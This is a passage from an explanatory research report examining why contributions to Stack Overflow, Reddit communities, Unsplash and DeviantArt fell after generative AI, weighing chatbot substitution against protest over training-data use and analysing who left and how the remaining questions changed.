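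However, a reaction to one announcement would more likely cause a sudden drop followed by a plateau, whereas the count kept falling through 2025 and into 2026. Meanwhile, the share of developers using AI tools in the company's annual survey rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Many of these tools now work inside code editors, so developers can get help without opening a browser. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues chose not to extend their comparison into this period. Good models had become available in Russia and China and had improved at mathematics, so the four platforms no longer showed what would have happened without AI.

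### Where posting fell most

After ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow tended to fall more for programming languages with more projects on GitHub. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues matched 69 of the site's subject tags with languages on GitHub, and found a correlation of −0.45 between a language's number of projects and the change in its posting trend. Python and JavaScript were among the worst affected. ChatGPT was trained on code from GitHub, so its training data included more code in the languages where posting fell most. Posts about CUDA, Nvidia's system for running computations on graphics cards, appeared to increase slightly, perhaps because more people were building AI.

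Burtch and colleagues found much the same pattern among topics. The number of questions about Python, SQL and the data-analysis library Pandas fell sharply, while the number about Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, or the business software framework Spring, fell much less. Answering questions about these cloud services and Spring often requires details of a company's own systems, which would not have been in a chatbot's training data.

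Protest would produce this pattern only if the angriest contributors happened to work in the programming languages ChatGPT handled best. Popular languages might also have run out of basic questions sooner, but that would have caused a gradual decline before November 2022, whereas both studies measured the change at ChatGPT's release.

Evidence from other Stack Exchange sites also suggests a cause other than protest. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes research by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University on seven of these communities. Where AI gave the best answers, the proportion of newcomers still taking part after one year fell by nearly half following ChatGPT's release. The number of committed regulars hardly changed. Newcomers have had little time to develop a grievance about how a company uses their answers, so protest is an unlikely reason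 for them to leave.

Researchers disagree about whether newcomers were the first to leave Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison platforms, first-time posts fell by 8%, posts by people with 1 to 10 earlier posts by 22%, posts by those with 11 to 100 by 22%, and posts by those with more than 100 by about 15%. Burtch and colleagues found instead that the average age of accounts asking questions rose, which suggests that newer users left. The paper in Information Systems Research also reported larger effects among inexperienced users. These measures need not agree, because an old account can have few posts, but by any of them heavy contributors were not the only people to leave.

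Votes don't suggest a mass departure by the best contributors either. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues counted the upvotes and downvotes that posts received in their first five weeks and found no significant change per post. Burtch and colleagues do report in their slides that answers became more likely to get more downvotes than upvotes, but they attribute this to a shrinking crowd of users.

### Questions or answers first

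Answers fell more than questions in the first six months, which seems to favour protest as an explanation. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated an average fall of 10% for questions alone and 15% for questions and answers together, although the estimate for questions is imprecise. Among people with more than ten earlier posts, answers fell more sharply than questions.

Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) separated asking from answering more carefully in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*. They looked at people who had posted at least ten times in the year before ChatGPT's release and whose posts were at least 80% questions or at least 80% answers. Immediately after the release, the habitual askers asked fewer questions and the habitual answerers wrote fewer answers. The answerers each wrote about 0.2 fewer answers a week, having averaged about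 3.8 a week a year earlier, but asked as many questions as before.

A boycott would probably have reduced both questions and answers. In the 2023 strike, many users stopped asking as well as answering. Someone who answers less but still asks questions has not turned against the site. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that answers fell because fewer visitors meant less recognition for those who wrote them. The study by Kim and colleagues has no comparison group, and its second year includes the strike, so the slower decline that followed the release could partly reflect protest, though the immediate drop could not.

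The number of answers per question had also begun to fall before ChatGPT. In *Stack Overflow's forum is dead thanks to AI* (jpluimers, 2026), a developer ran Data Explorer queries that include deleted posts. The queries show more than one answer per question until about 2018 and fewer than one from 2020. Kim and colleagues' data have about 1.4 answers per question for 2021 to 2023, but they come from the public archive, which leaves out deleted posts. Deleted questions may be the ones least likely to have had answers, which could help explain the higher figure.

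The same shortage appears on a smaller site in the network. On Stack Exchange's site for developers who use the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, according to *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026). The typical wait for a first answer still rose every year, from 3.4 hours to 12.8, even though there were far fewer questions to answer. Answerers must have left, become less active or found the remaining questions harder. The waiting times cannot show which, or whether resentment played a part.

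### Why Reddit did not follow

Reddit had a much larger protest than Stack Overflow but no comparable collapse. Burtch and colleagues found no decline up to March 2023 in Reddit communities devoted to the same programming topics. They think social ties protected those communities, because a chatbot can supply information but can't replace the company of other members.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, tested a wider range of subjects. They compared 26 communities where a chatbot could answer most questions directly, such as r/techsupport, r/AskDocs and r/personalfinance, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting, where people mostly share projects and photographs. From the winter and spring before ChatGPT to the same months a year later, posts in the 26 communities rose by 5% relative to posts in the hobby communities. The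 true change could have been zero, but the result rules out a fall of more than 3.4%. The researchers warn that a study of this size can reliably detect only falls of about 14% or more.

Social ties are a less convincing explanation for these communities, where many people arrive with a factual question and may never return. They may still want a person's judgement on their own case. Reddit's looser rules could also matter, because they let users ask for opinions and discuss a problem at length. Whatever the reason, people sometimes still ask questions in public that a chatbot could answer.

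Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated their calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, when it should have found no effect. For communities devoted to idle curiosity, such as r/explainlikeimfive, they estimated an 18% loss of posts after ChatGPT's release, but these communities had already been losing about 18% a year for at least five years. The researchers argue that similar long-running declines could have produced the published estimates for other communities, including those on Stack Overflow. This is a fair criticism of Burtch and colleagues, who made comparisons with the previous year, but it is less serious for del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who compared platforms over the same months. Such a decline also can't plausibly explain why Stack Overflow had 92% fewer questions in 2025 than in 2022.

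Later figures show no delayed collapse on Reddit. Ibrahim and Zaki found that posts in the 24 informational communities with complete data rose by 24% relative to the hobby communities between 2021–22 and 2024–25. They don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT, because Google made a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024 and began showing AI-written summaries in its search results that May. AI-written posts explain little of the rise, since their share grew by only 2 to 3 percentage points more in those informational communities than in the hobby ones.

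The same data show a temporary change during the blackout and its aftermath. From June to August 2023, while many communities restricted posting, posts in the informational communities were up by about 40% relative to the hobby communities, which suggests that the restrictions hit hobby communities harder. The gap then shrank, widened again in early 2024 after the Google deal, and gradually fell back towards zero during 2025. A boycott of Reddit for selling data to Google would be hard to see in these figures if it reduced posting in both groups equally, but it clearly didn't empty the communities that hold the most useful answers.

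### Strict moderation before ChatGPT

Stack Overflow's moderators close questions that are unclear, off-topic or duplicates of earlier ones. This keeps the archive tidy but can discourage new users. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to about 2014, eight years before ChatGPT was released.

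Programmers had other reasons to go elsewhere. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* mentions video tutorials and, from about 2020, groups on the chat services Discord and Telegram where people could ask questions more casually. The developer who ran the queries on deleted posts adds that people had already asked most of the basic questions and that many discussions had moved to GitHub. These causes are hard to separate from moderation because they would all produce a slow decline and they all began before 2022.

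Together they still leave most of the recent fall unexplained. The number of questions fell by about 8% a year from 2016 to 2022, or by 15% a year measured from 2020, when the pandemic had pushed the total up. If the slower rate had continued, the site would have received about 1.05 million questions in 2025, compared with about 820,000 at the faster rate. It received 108,981, which is 87–90% below those projections.

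Moderation may still have sped up the switch to chatbots. Someone whose question might be closed within minutes has more reason to try a chatbot than someone who expects a friendly reply. If so, the effects of moderation and AI can't be added together, and gentler moderation might have kept some users after 2022. Reddit's experience is consistent with this, though the two sites differ too much for the comparison to prove it.

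### Stack Overflow's reply

On 29 October 2026, Stack Overflow's senior vice-president of community responded to reports of the site's death in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). The executive accepted that "AI has changed developer behavior". In the company's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check AI-written answers.

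This is direct evidence of substitution, and a company has little reason to exaggerate how many of its users have found an alternative, though it would have reason to prefer that explanation to anger at its own decisions. The survey item was about simple questions, so it doesn't show why people stopped writing answers. An earlier survey gives only weak support for a link between using ChatGPT and contributing less. Among respondents in 2023, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that ChatGPT users were 0.8 percentage points less likely than similar non-users to post weekly, but people who had left the site were less likely to take the survey.

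The company is right that a question count doesn't measure how much people use the existing answers or how well the business is doing. Developers may now read an old Stack Overflow answer through an AI tool without visiting the site. The company also sells data and workplace software, and it has started an exchange where AI agents can share solutions. But the surviving archive doesn't replace the new questions and answers that used to arrive every day.

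### How large the effect of protest could be

By a rough calculation, the May 2024 protest accounts for only a small part of the decline in questions. Between November 2022 and December 2024, the number of new questions fell by about 91,000 a month. Stack Overflow's chief executive put the number of protesters in the low hundreds. If 300 people who each asked ten questions a month had all stopped, they would account for about 3% of that fall. It would take about 9,000 such people to account for all of it. Most protesters were angry about their answers, so their effect on the number of questions was probably smaller still.

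The calculation leaves out anyone who resented the deal and left without saying so, as well as people with a different complaint about AI. In interviews for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026), one participant had muted subjects full of AI-written spam, and another had moved to smaller specialist groups because "they still feel human". They were avoiding AI's effects on their communities, not protesting against training or switching to a chatbot. Removing the spam might bring them back, but better terms for training data would not.

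Individual posting histories could narrow the range. If resentment drove people away, critics of the deal should have cut their posting after 6 May 2024 more than similar contributors who had said nothing, including in subjects where chatbots were weak. Interviews with people who stopped posting then would help show how many had simply found a quicker way to get an answer.

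## Do the most knowledgeable contributors leave first?

The most knowledgeable contributors do not generally leave first. On Stack Overflow, less established users tended to leave before those with high reputations, although departures among high-reputation users later sped up. On DeviantArt, where artists publish their work, more popular artists did not hold back more of it than others did. The clearest sign that experts react more strongly comes from the photography site Unsplash, where people with professional equipment reduced their uploads more than others did. The studies define expertise differently, which explains part of their disagreement.

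### Photographers whose work became training data

*AI and the Dynamic Supply of Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2025) studies how people react when their work becomes training data, using a release by the photo site Unsplash. Unsplash hosts about 6 million pictures, most of which anyone may use for free, even commercially. In August 2020 it released a dataset of 25,000 photographs that companies could download in bulk and use to train commercial AI. It also released data on its whole catalogue, but only for non-commercial work by researchers who applied. Photographers couldn't opt out, and Unsplash didn't pay them.

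Unsplash picked the photographs almost arbitrarily, which supports a causal interpretation of what followed. Its database query selected pictures that image-recognition software had labelled "nature" with more than 90% confidence, that the site's editors had chosen for display, and that were still online. The query was limited to 25,000 results and didn't specify an order, so the database returned whichever eligible pictures it reached first. Peukert and colleagues tested whether a picture's place in the list depended on its age or popularity, or on how popular or productive its photographer was. Only the software's confidence score was significantly related to the order, and all these features together explained about 0.03% of the variation.

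The researchers then compared 8,298 photographers who had at least one picture in the dataset with 3,754 whose pictures met the same conditions but were not selected. They used difference-in-differences, the method behind the main estimates of ChatGPT's effect on Stack Overflow, to measure the change in each photographer's monthly uploads. The two groups' upload trends did not differ significantly over the 18 months before the release.

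| Outcome | Starting point | Effect on included photographers |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads per month | 2.90 | 1.11 fewer (−38%) |
| Chance of uploading anything in a month | 26.4% | 6.9 percentage points lower |
| Accounts surviving to May 2023 | 96.2% in the comparison group | 0.75 percentage points lower |
| Photographs surviving to May 2023 | 90.8% in the comparison group | 2.2 percentage points higher |

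Photographers mainly contributed less new work, and few left outright. The difference in account survival amounts to about 60 extra departures among the 8,298 photographers whose work was in the dataset, and the estimate is only weakly significant. (The paper's text reverses the two groups' deletion rates, but its estimates show more departures among the included photographers.) Photographers also did not rush to delete the pictures in the dataset, which were slightly more likely to stay online than similar ones.

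Peukert and colleagues say that uploads fell by about 40% among users who remained active. However, their average counts a month without uploads as zero, so it also includes people who kept their accounts but stopped uploading.

The query selected photographs rather than photographers, which weakens the comparison. Someone with fifty eligible pictures was much more likely to have one included than someone with two, so the included photographers were more productive from the start. In the paper's chart, they averaged 3.44 uploads a month before the release, while comparison photographers averaged 1.33. If everyone's uploads had halved for some unrelated reason, the included photographers would have lost about one more upload a month than the others, which is close to the estimated effect. A Poisson model avoids this problem because it compares percentage changes. The researchers report that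 their results are broadly similar under such a model, though sensitive to the most prolific users.

The researchers also compared Unsplash uploads with Instagram posts for 1,084 people who used both sites. Included photographers cut their Unsplash uploads by about 0.5 a month, from an average of 2.0, but posted as much on Instagram as before. Comparison photographers' uploads to the two sites did not diverge. A general loss of interest in photography, or in Unsplash, would not produce this pattern. The check covers only less active Instagram users, because the researchers could see only the latest 20 posts on each account and had to drop anyone whose 20 posts all came after the release.

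The effect also grew over time, from 34% before August 2022 to 49% afterwards. That month Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could run on their own computers. Photographers may have taken the threat more seriously once they could see what such models produced. Unsplash started a paid service, Unsplash+, in October 2022, so part of the later fall may have happened because photographers were saving work for it.

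### A similar fall on DeviantArt

Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, found a smaller reduction on DeviantArt. On 11 November 2022 the site introduced an image generator, DreamUp, and made every artwork on the site available as training data by default. Artists protested, and two days later DeviantArt changed the default to exclude their work unless they agreed.

Lin compared 4,388 digital artists, whose dragons and fantasy characters an image generator can easily imitate, with 559 makers of physical crafts such as jewellery and dolls. None of them labelled any of their work as AI-generated. Relative to the craft makers, the digital artists published 21% fewer works a month from November 2022 to December 2023. That estimate comes from a Poisson model, which suits these data because about 70% of the monthly counts are zero. The fall estimated with an ordinary linear model is 12%, which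 is not statistically distinguishable from no change.

Among 1,467 artists who used both DeviantArt and Instagram, digital artists published 24% fewer works on DeviantArt but, as with Unsplash's contributors, showed no significant change on Instagram. Other image generators had become public earlier in 2022, so digital artists had reasons to worry wherever they posted, but the difference between the two sites suggests that DeviantArt's own decision mattered.

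Lin found no measurable increase in the number of artists who stopped publishing altogether. But the sample leaves out anyone who closed an account before Lin collected the data, and digital artists may have done so more often than craft makers. Huang, Fu and Ghose, whose work Lin summarises, found a fall of 40–50% on LOFTER, another art site, after it added an image generator. Artists did not return to their old rate when LOFTER removed the generator.

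### Whether experts cut back more

On Unsplash, the fall was larger among people who looked like professionals and among those with several pictures in the dataset.

| Included photographers | Fewer uploads a month |
|---|---|
| Without professional equipment | 0.67 |
| With professional equipment | 1.18 |
| Without an "Available for hire" badge | 0.72 |
| With an "Available for hire" badge | 1.61 |
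| With one picture in the dataset | 0.31 (22%) |
| With several pictures in the dataset | 2.28 (45%) |

These measures capture skill only loosely. Peukert and colleagues counted photographers as having professional equipment if any earlier picture had an exposure longer than five seconds, was taken with a long lens, or was taken with a camera from a list of brands that includes Canon and Nikon. Many hobbyists would qualify. The badge is a better sign that someone works as a photographer, but it shows that they want clients, not that they are skilled.

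The first four rows also show numbers of pictures rather than percentages, and professionals may have had more uploads to cut. The same problem affects the finding on prolific users. When the researchers left out particularly prolific people, the fall became smaller in number but larger as a percentage, at 40–45%. Heavy contributors therefore removed the most pictures, but they didn't necessarily react more strongly than anyone else. The number of missing pictures matters most for a training corpus, but the percentage is more useful for learning whether experts are quicker to withdraw.

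DeviantArt allows a more direct test, because viewers' reactions give some indication of an artist's skill. Lin divided the digital artists into three equal groups by how often their work was downloaded in 2020. The most downloaded group cut its output by 21%, the middle group by 27% and the least downloaded by 16%. When Lin grouped the artists by how many viewers had marked their work as a favourite that year, the falls were 22%, 21% and 22%. None of the differences between groups is statistically significant. However, all the artists had appeared in the site's daily selection of featured work, so even the least popular were fairly accomplished, and the study can't show whether beginners responded differently.

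### What kind of work went missing

Artists could also lower the quality of what they publish by withholding their best pieces. To test this, Lin matched each digital artist's posts across DeviantArt and Instagram and counted the likes and comments they received on Instagram. Before DreamUp arrived, works that an artist posted on both sites received more likes than those the same artist posted only on Instagram, which suggests that artists chose their better pieces for DeviantArt. That gap did not change significantly afterward. Individual artists therefore posted fewer works on DeviantArt but of about the same quality, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small change.

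Unsplash seems to have lost a larger share of its good uploads than of its uploads overall. Total uploads fell by 38%, but those its editors chose to display fell by 60%, and nature photographs among those fell by 69%. Some of this drop could have happened anyway, because every included photographer had recently impressed the editors and might not have kept that up, but the same was true of every comparison photographer.

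Peukert and colleagues also measured how far new uploads differed from older ones. Photographers attach about ten keywords to each picture. The researchers turned each set of keywords into a list of numbers, so that pictures with related keywords had similar lists, and compared every new upload with all the pictures on the site before 25 June 2019. Variety depends on a new picture's average similarity to this older stock, with a higher average meaning less variety. Novelty depends on the number of close matches,

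Nᵢ = Σⱼ 1[s(xᵢ, xⱼ) > θ]

where s is the similarity between new picture i and old picture j, and θ is a threshold of 0.8 or 0.9. The expression in brackets counts 1 for each old picture above the threshold and 0 for the rest, so a higher total means less novelty.

Average similarity rose by about 5% for included photographers relative to the comparison group. The number of close matches rose by 29% at the lower threshold and 14% at the higher one. But when the researchers compared photographers only with their own earlier work, average similarity rose by just 2% and the number of close matches did not change significantly. Individuals kept taking much the same pictures, but the mix changed because photographers with more unusual subjects made up a smaller share of those still uploading.

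This is the best evidence in either study that withdrawal disproportionately removes distinctive work. But it is based on keywords, which describe a picture's subject and not how well the photographer treated it, so a superb photograph of a common subject such as a mountain lake would score as unoriginal.

### If Unsplash had released everything

The dataset drew on only about 4% of Unsplash's contributors, so it had little effect on the total supply of pictures. To estimate the effect of a larger release, Peukert and colleagues used the formula

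g = ḡ × (1 − λ + λr)

where g is the growth in pictures per contributor, ḡ is what that growth would have been without the release, λ is the share of contributors included, and r is the rate at which included photographers kept uploading, about 0.6 of normal. Pictures per contributor actually grew by 51% between June 2020 and May 2023. With λ at 0.042, the formula puts growth without the release at about 52%, so the dataset reduced the flow of new pictures by roughly 2%.

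If the release had covered the entire catalogue, λ would equal 1 and growth would have been 31%, or 39% less than it was. The calculation does not support the larger figure in the paper's introduction, which says that supply would have fallen by half.

Even 39% holds only if every contributor would have reacted like the included photographers, all of whom had taken nature pictures that the editors liked. People who upload an occasional snapshot may care less, but a release that affected everyone would have attracted more attention. The researchers also suggest, based on a straight-line reading of other experiments, that losing 2% of the data could make an AI model 1.4–2% worse. This probably overstates the harm to a model that already has plenty of data, since learning curves usually flatten as data grows.

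### High-reputation users on Stack Overflow

Kenny Ching's research at the University of Auckland Business School bears more directly on written expertise. InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026) reports that Ching followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. Less established users tended to leave first. After generative AI became widely available in 2022, departures among high-reputation users sped up and steadily closed the gap with less established users, whose departures did not speed up in the same way.

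Experts can start leaving at a faster rate and still be less likely to leave than newer users, so Ching's result does not mean that experts left first. Suppose that 4% of newer users leave every month, while the rate among experts rises from 1% to 3%. The experts' rate has tripled but is still lower than the newer users' rate. These figures are invented, and the press account does not give the real ones.

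Ching's explanation is "signal compression". Before chatbots, weak programmers struggled to write convincing answers to hard questions, so a convincing answer was a sign of skill. Now a beginner can generate one in seconds. If readers can't tell it from an expert's answer, experts gain less recognition, and those who spent years acquiring their knowledge lose the most. Some therefore decide answering is no longer worth the effort.

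Kim and colleagues found that the advantage of experts' answers grew after ChatGPT's release, although it should have shrunk if the explanation above were complete. They studied 20,650 habitual answerers and 11,324 habitual askers on Stack Overflow, and measured how often the person who posted a question accepted their answer to it. After the release, the share of accepted answers rose by about 2.3 percentage points for the habitual answerers and fell by 2.0 points for the habitual askers. The habitual askers' answers also became more similar to an OpenAI model's answers to the same questions, which suggests that some of them were using a chatbot. The people who posted questions could apparently still tell which answers worked, perhaps by running the code.

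This result makes it harder to argue that expert answers had lost their visible advantage in ChatGPT's first year, but it doesn't refute signal compression. Acceptance is one person's decision, and experts may feel less appreciated even as a larger share of their answers is accepted. They may also have become choosier about which questions to answer.

In the same study, 3.3% of the questions that habitual answerers asked after ChatGPT's release carried a subject tag that had not existed before, compared with 1.9% for habitual askers. This is a reason to worry about losing habitual answerers, since their questions as well as their answers help keep the archive up to date.

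### Why the studies disagree

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four similar platforms and found that experienced and inexperienced users both contributed less after ChatGPT's release. This seems to conflict with Ching's result, and neither result exactly matches the findings from Unsplash. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things.

| Study | Sign of expertise | Period after the change | Result |
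|---|---|---|---|
| Peukert and colleagues | Equipment, availability for hire, output | Nearly three years | Larger falls in number among professionals and prolific users |
| Lin | Popularity of earlier work | 14 months | No clear difference |
| Ching, as reported by InfrastructureNews | Reputation points | Part of a 17-month study | Less established users left first, but experts' departures sped up |
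| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Number of earlier posts | Six months | All groups cut back, first-time posters least |
| Kim and colleagues | Whether someone mostly answered or asked | One year | Habitual answerers wrote fewer answers |

Reputation and experience are imperfect signs of knowledge. Wang, German and colleagues point out in *Is reputation on Stack Overflow always a good indicator for users' expertise?* that users can earn reputation points in ways that need little expertise, such as asking good questions. Points also accumulate over time, so a high total partly reflects how long someone has been a member. The number of earlier posts also depends partly on length of membership, and it doesn't measure the quality of those posts. None of the Stack Overflow studies checked whether the people who left gave better answers than those who stayed.

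The two studies also measured different outcomes. Ching looked at who left, whereas del Rio-Chanona and colleagues looked at how much each group posted. An expert who goes from ten answers a week to one has not left but contributes far less. Averages can also mislead when people drop out. Kim and colleagues report that habitual askers wrote more answers per person after ChatGPT's release. But the number of them who answered anything fell from 7,308 in the year before to 3,413 in the year after. The average rose largely because those who had answered only occasionally stopped.

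Timing probably explains some of the rest. If high-reputation users left at an increasing rate, a study that ended six months after ChatGPT's release would have captured only the start of their departure. Habit or a sense of obligation to the site might keep experts posting for a while after casual users have gone. But photographers on Unsplash reacted within months of the release, so timing alone isn't enough to explain the difference. They were reacting to a different event, though, in which the site had handed over their own work.

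### Why contributors stop

Four motives could explain these results: lost income, lost recognition, objections to having one's work used without consent, and a shortage of questions to answer.

Income is the motive that best fits the professionals on Unsplash. In comments on photography sites, some argued that the dataset would devalue their work and help put stock photographers out of business. Photographers with the "available for hire" badge cut their new uploads by more than others did, but their pictures in the dataset were somewhat more likely to stay online, where an old portfolio can still attract clients. On DeviantArt, Lin found no clear loss of audience that would explain the fall in output. Views and downloads per work held up, as did the prices of paid downloads. The artists may have feared future competition from AI-made art.

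Stack Overflow doesn't pay for answers, but a strong record there can help someone find work. Xu, Nian and Cabral found in *What Makes Geeks Tick?* that users cut the activity that earns reputation by 23.7% after starting a new job, and cut other activity by less. This suggests that some people had been answering partly to impress employers. If employers come to assume that a chatbot wrote the answers, people will lose that reason to contribute, much as Ching's theory predicts.

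Recognition also matters for its own sake. Participants in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* still valued badges, but wanted sites to award them for quality and upkeep instead of speed. One said that arguments over who had used AI were enough to drive them away from a discussion. The effect of recognition alone is difficult to measure. *Good Question!* (2026) describes an experiment that randomly assigned 22,856 Stack Overflow users to receive zero, one or two anonymous upvotes on their questions. An upvote also moves a question up the rankings and makes an answer more likely, so a user who posts more afterward may be responding to the praise or to the help that followed.

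Objection to the use of their work without consent is the most likely explanation for artists on DeviantArt, who began to protest when they learned of the default setting and cut back only on that site. Some of the Unsplash evidence also supports this explanation, since included photographers were three times as likely as comparison photographers to join Unsplash+, which forbids AI training. But Unsplash+ also pays contributors, so it's unclear whether they joined for control or money. Stack Overflow users complained after the OpenAI deal, but the complaints don't show whether those users stopped posting.

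A shortage of questions could also explain the decline, even if experts have no grievance, because someone who enjoys solving problems will write fewer answers when people bring fewer problems to the site. Kim and colleagues say that their data cannot identify motives, and that a fall in answers could reflect either dissatisfaction with the site's policies or a feeling that contributing had become less worthwhile. Measuring the share of suitable questions that each expert answers would help narrow this down. If that share stays constant while their total number of answers falls, the expert has not withdrawn. If the share also falls, resentment or lost recognition becomes more likely.

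### From photographs to written answers

The Unsplash study gives better evidence than research on Stack Overflow that inclusion in training data can, by itself, make people contribute less. In August 2020 no popular image generator could replace Unsplash, so photographers were reacting to the use of their work and not to a new substitute for the site. ChatGPT, by contrast, gave programmers a substitute for Stack Overflow at the same time as it drew attention to how AI companies had used their answers.

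The effect may not be the same size for text. Many photographers sell similar work elsewhere, which gives them a financial reason to hold back, whereas few people make a living from answering programming questions. Photographers can also upload whenever they like, but programmers can only answer questions that someone has asked. And a photographer who leaves Unsplash can show the same pictures on Instagram, while a programmer who leaves Stack Overflow may find nobody on other sites with the same problem.

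Photographs also reveal little about accuracy, which matters most in expert writing, because a picture of a lake can't be right or wrong in the way a dosage or a line of code can. Two answers can share nearly all their keywords and differ only in the detail that makes one of them work. The novelty measure that suits photographs would therefore miss the loss of the correct answer.

A comparable experiment with text would require a question-and-answer site to license a randomly chosen part of its archive and then track the writers. Stack Overflow's agreement with OpenAI covered all of the site's questions and answers, so there was no similar group of contributors outside the deal to compare them with.

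## How does the mix of available text change?

Questions posted on Stack Overflow since ChatGPT's release are, on average, harder and more unusual than earlier ones. But the total has fallen so far that the number of hard questions has almost certainly fallen too. A growing minority of websites also ask AI crawlers not to crawl them. Reputable news outlets do this far more often than shops, startups or partisan sites, so the text that stays open to crawlers is not a fair sample of what people publish.

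The change on Stack Overflow is probably mostly substitution, whereas blocking is withdrawal by website owners.

### Harder questions, but fewer of them

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,272,334 Stack Overflow questions about 30 programming languages, posted from November 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, to November 2025, three years after it. It focuses most closely on Python, the language with the most questions.

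To measure difficulty, four trained people sorted 324 questions into basic, intermediate and advanced. All four agreed on 124 of them. The researchers used those 124 to test an AI model, Qwen3-30B, which then labelled 54,600 Python questions, 30 for each day of the study.

| Difficulty | Share before ChatGPT | Share three years after |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% |
| Intermediate | 53.3% | 35.1% |
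| Advanced | 15% | 53.8% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100%, probably because some figures are averages and others come from particular weeks.)

The 124 questions are a lenient test because they are the clear cases. At least one person disagreed about each of the other 200, and a model could still be unreliable on those. Han and colleagues found similar patterns with another AI model, but the two models might share a bias. For example, if both tended to rate long questions as hard, they would exaggerate the trend, because questions on the site got longer.

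Cyclomatic complexity, a simpler measure, rose much less. It counts the decision points in a piece of code, such as loops and "if" statements. In the 13 languages with enough code to analyse, it ended the study about 4.9% above the level projected from the earlier trend. It is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a hard question can be about three lines of code. Because this measure rose 4.9% and the other rose more than threefold, they are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

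The shares also don't show how steeply the number of questions fell. If the Python shares applied to the whole site, advanced questions would have dropped 86%, from about 16,400 in November 2022 to 2,200 in December 2025. Han and colleagues estimate a smaller fall in total questions, to about 80% below the earlier trend. Even with that smaller fall, there would be about 28% fewer advanced questions than if both the trend and the 15% share had continued.

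### Common subjects lose share to rare ones

Han and colleagues also expected that people would first stop asking about the subjects that appeared most often in models' training data. They had no direct measure of how often a subject appeared, so they used the number of earlier Stack Overflow questions about it. They used software to sort the Python questions into 50 topics, then compared the ten most common before ChatGPT with the ten rarest. The common topics included loops and the numerical library NumPy, while the rare ones included automated testing and Kafka, a system for handling streams of data.

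Common topics lost share after ChatGPT's release, and rare ones gained it. The same happened with the subject tags users attach to their questions. Topics chosen for their past popularity often lose some share later by chance, so the researchers repeated the analysis for 2019 to 2022 and found no similar shift.

Chatbots take over the questions they have seen many times, so new questions became more varied, spreading more evenly across subjects. On Unsplash, variety fell after photographers reacted to the use of their work, possibly because a grievance can drive away people with unusual work. Substitution and withdrawal may therefore change the mix in opposite directions.

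Some subjects were rare before ChatGPT only because they were new. The tag for OpenAI's programming interface grew from 0.008% to 0.150% of the total as developers started building on OpenAI's models. These questions would probably have multiplied even if nobody had used a chatbot for programming help.

Han and colleagues' estimates are too imprecise to support their conclusion that the loss of easy questions is concentrated almost entirely in well-documented subjects. After ChatGPT's release, the weekly trend in the share of basic questions worsened by 0.13 percentage points for common tags and 0.11 for rare ones. Only the figure for common tags is statistically significant, but rare tags have so few questions that any estimate for them is imprecise. The shift could have been much the same in both groups.

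### Questions that nobody had asked before

Neha Sharma of the Wharton School and Simin Li of Tulane University studied the novelty of about 9.3 million Stack Overflow questions from 2018 to 2023. They counted a question as novel if its tags had never appeared together before. Sharma told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, that this usually means someone is combining tools in a way nobody has documented.

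In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or 10,669 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or 1,672 a month. By the seventh month, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total, the highest share between 2020 and 2023.

Most of the increase in the share of novel questions came from the loss of familiar ones. The published percentages imply that people had been asking about 79,600 familiar questions and 42,900 novel ones a month, so 35.0% were novel. After the average changes in both, the share would be 39.2%. If the number of novel questions had not risen, the share would still have reached 38.3%, a rise about four-fifths as large.

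Sharma and Li's result is nevertheless unusual because the number of novel questions rose along with their share. That increase cannot have lasted, because even if all 4,166 questions posted in December 2025 had been novel, there would have been about 90% fewer novel questions than in a typical month before ChatGPT.

### Whether the remaining posts are better

Several researchers think the questions still posted on Q&A platforms are better on average. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* reports a substantial rise in their quality and attributes it partly to people taking simpler questions to ChatGPT.

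Quinn and Gutt (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) on Knowledge Seeking*, traced the change to people who rarely asked questions. They grouped Stack Exchange users by how often they had asked questions in the past. After ChatGPT's release, casual users asked about 18.2% fewer questions, and the questions they still asked were more complex and more novel. The complexity and novelty of frequent askers' questions did not change. Average complexity therefore rose because casual users asked fewer easy questions.

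In a summary from the Rotterdam School of Management (2025), Gutt suggests that this trend may improve the data available for training AI. He also warns that the public loses knowledge when questions move to private services such as ChatGPT. Both could be true, since the average public post could improve while the total amount of public knowledge shrinks.

In *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), Helic and Santos analysed about six million posts from May 2021 to May 2023, including both questions and answers, and used the first year as a comparison. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the average question grew from about 39 lines to 43.5 and the average answer from 20.5 lines to 22. Among Python questions, the share about basic data structures fell from 17.8% to 13.0%.

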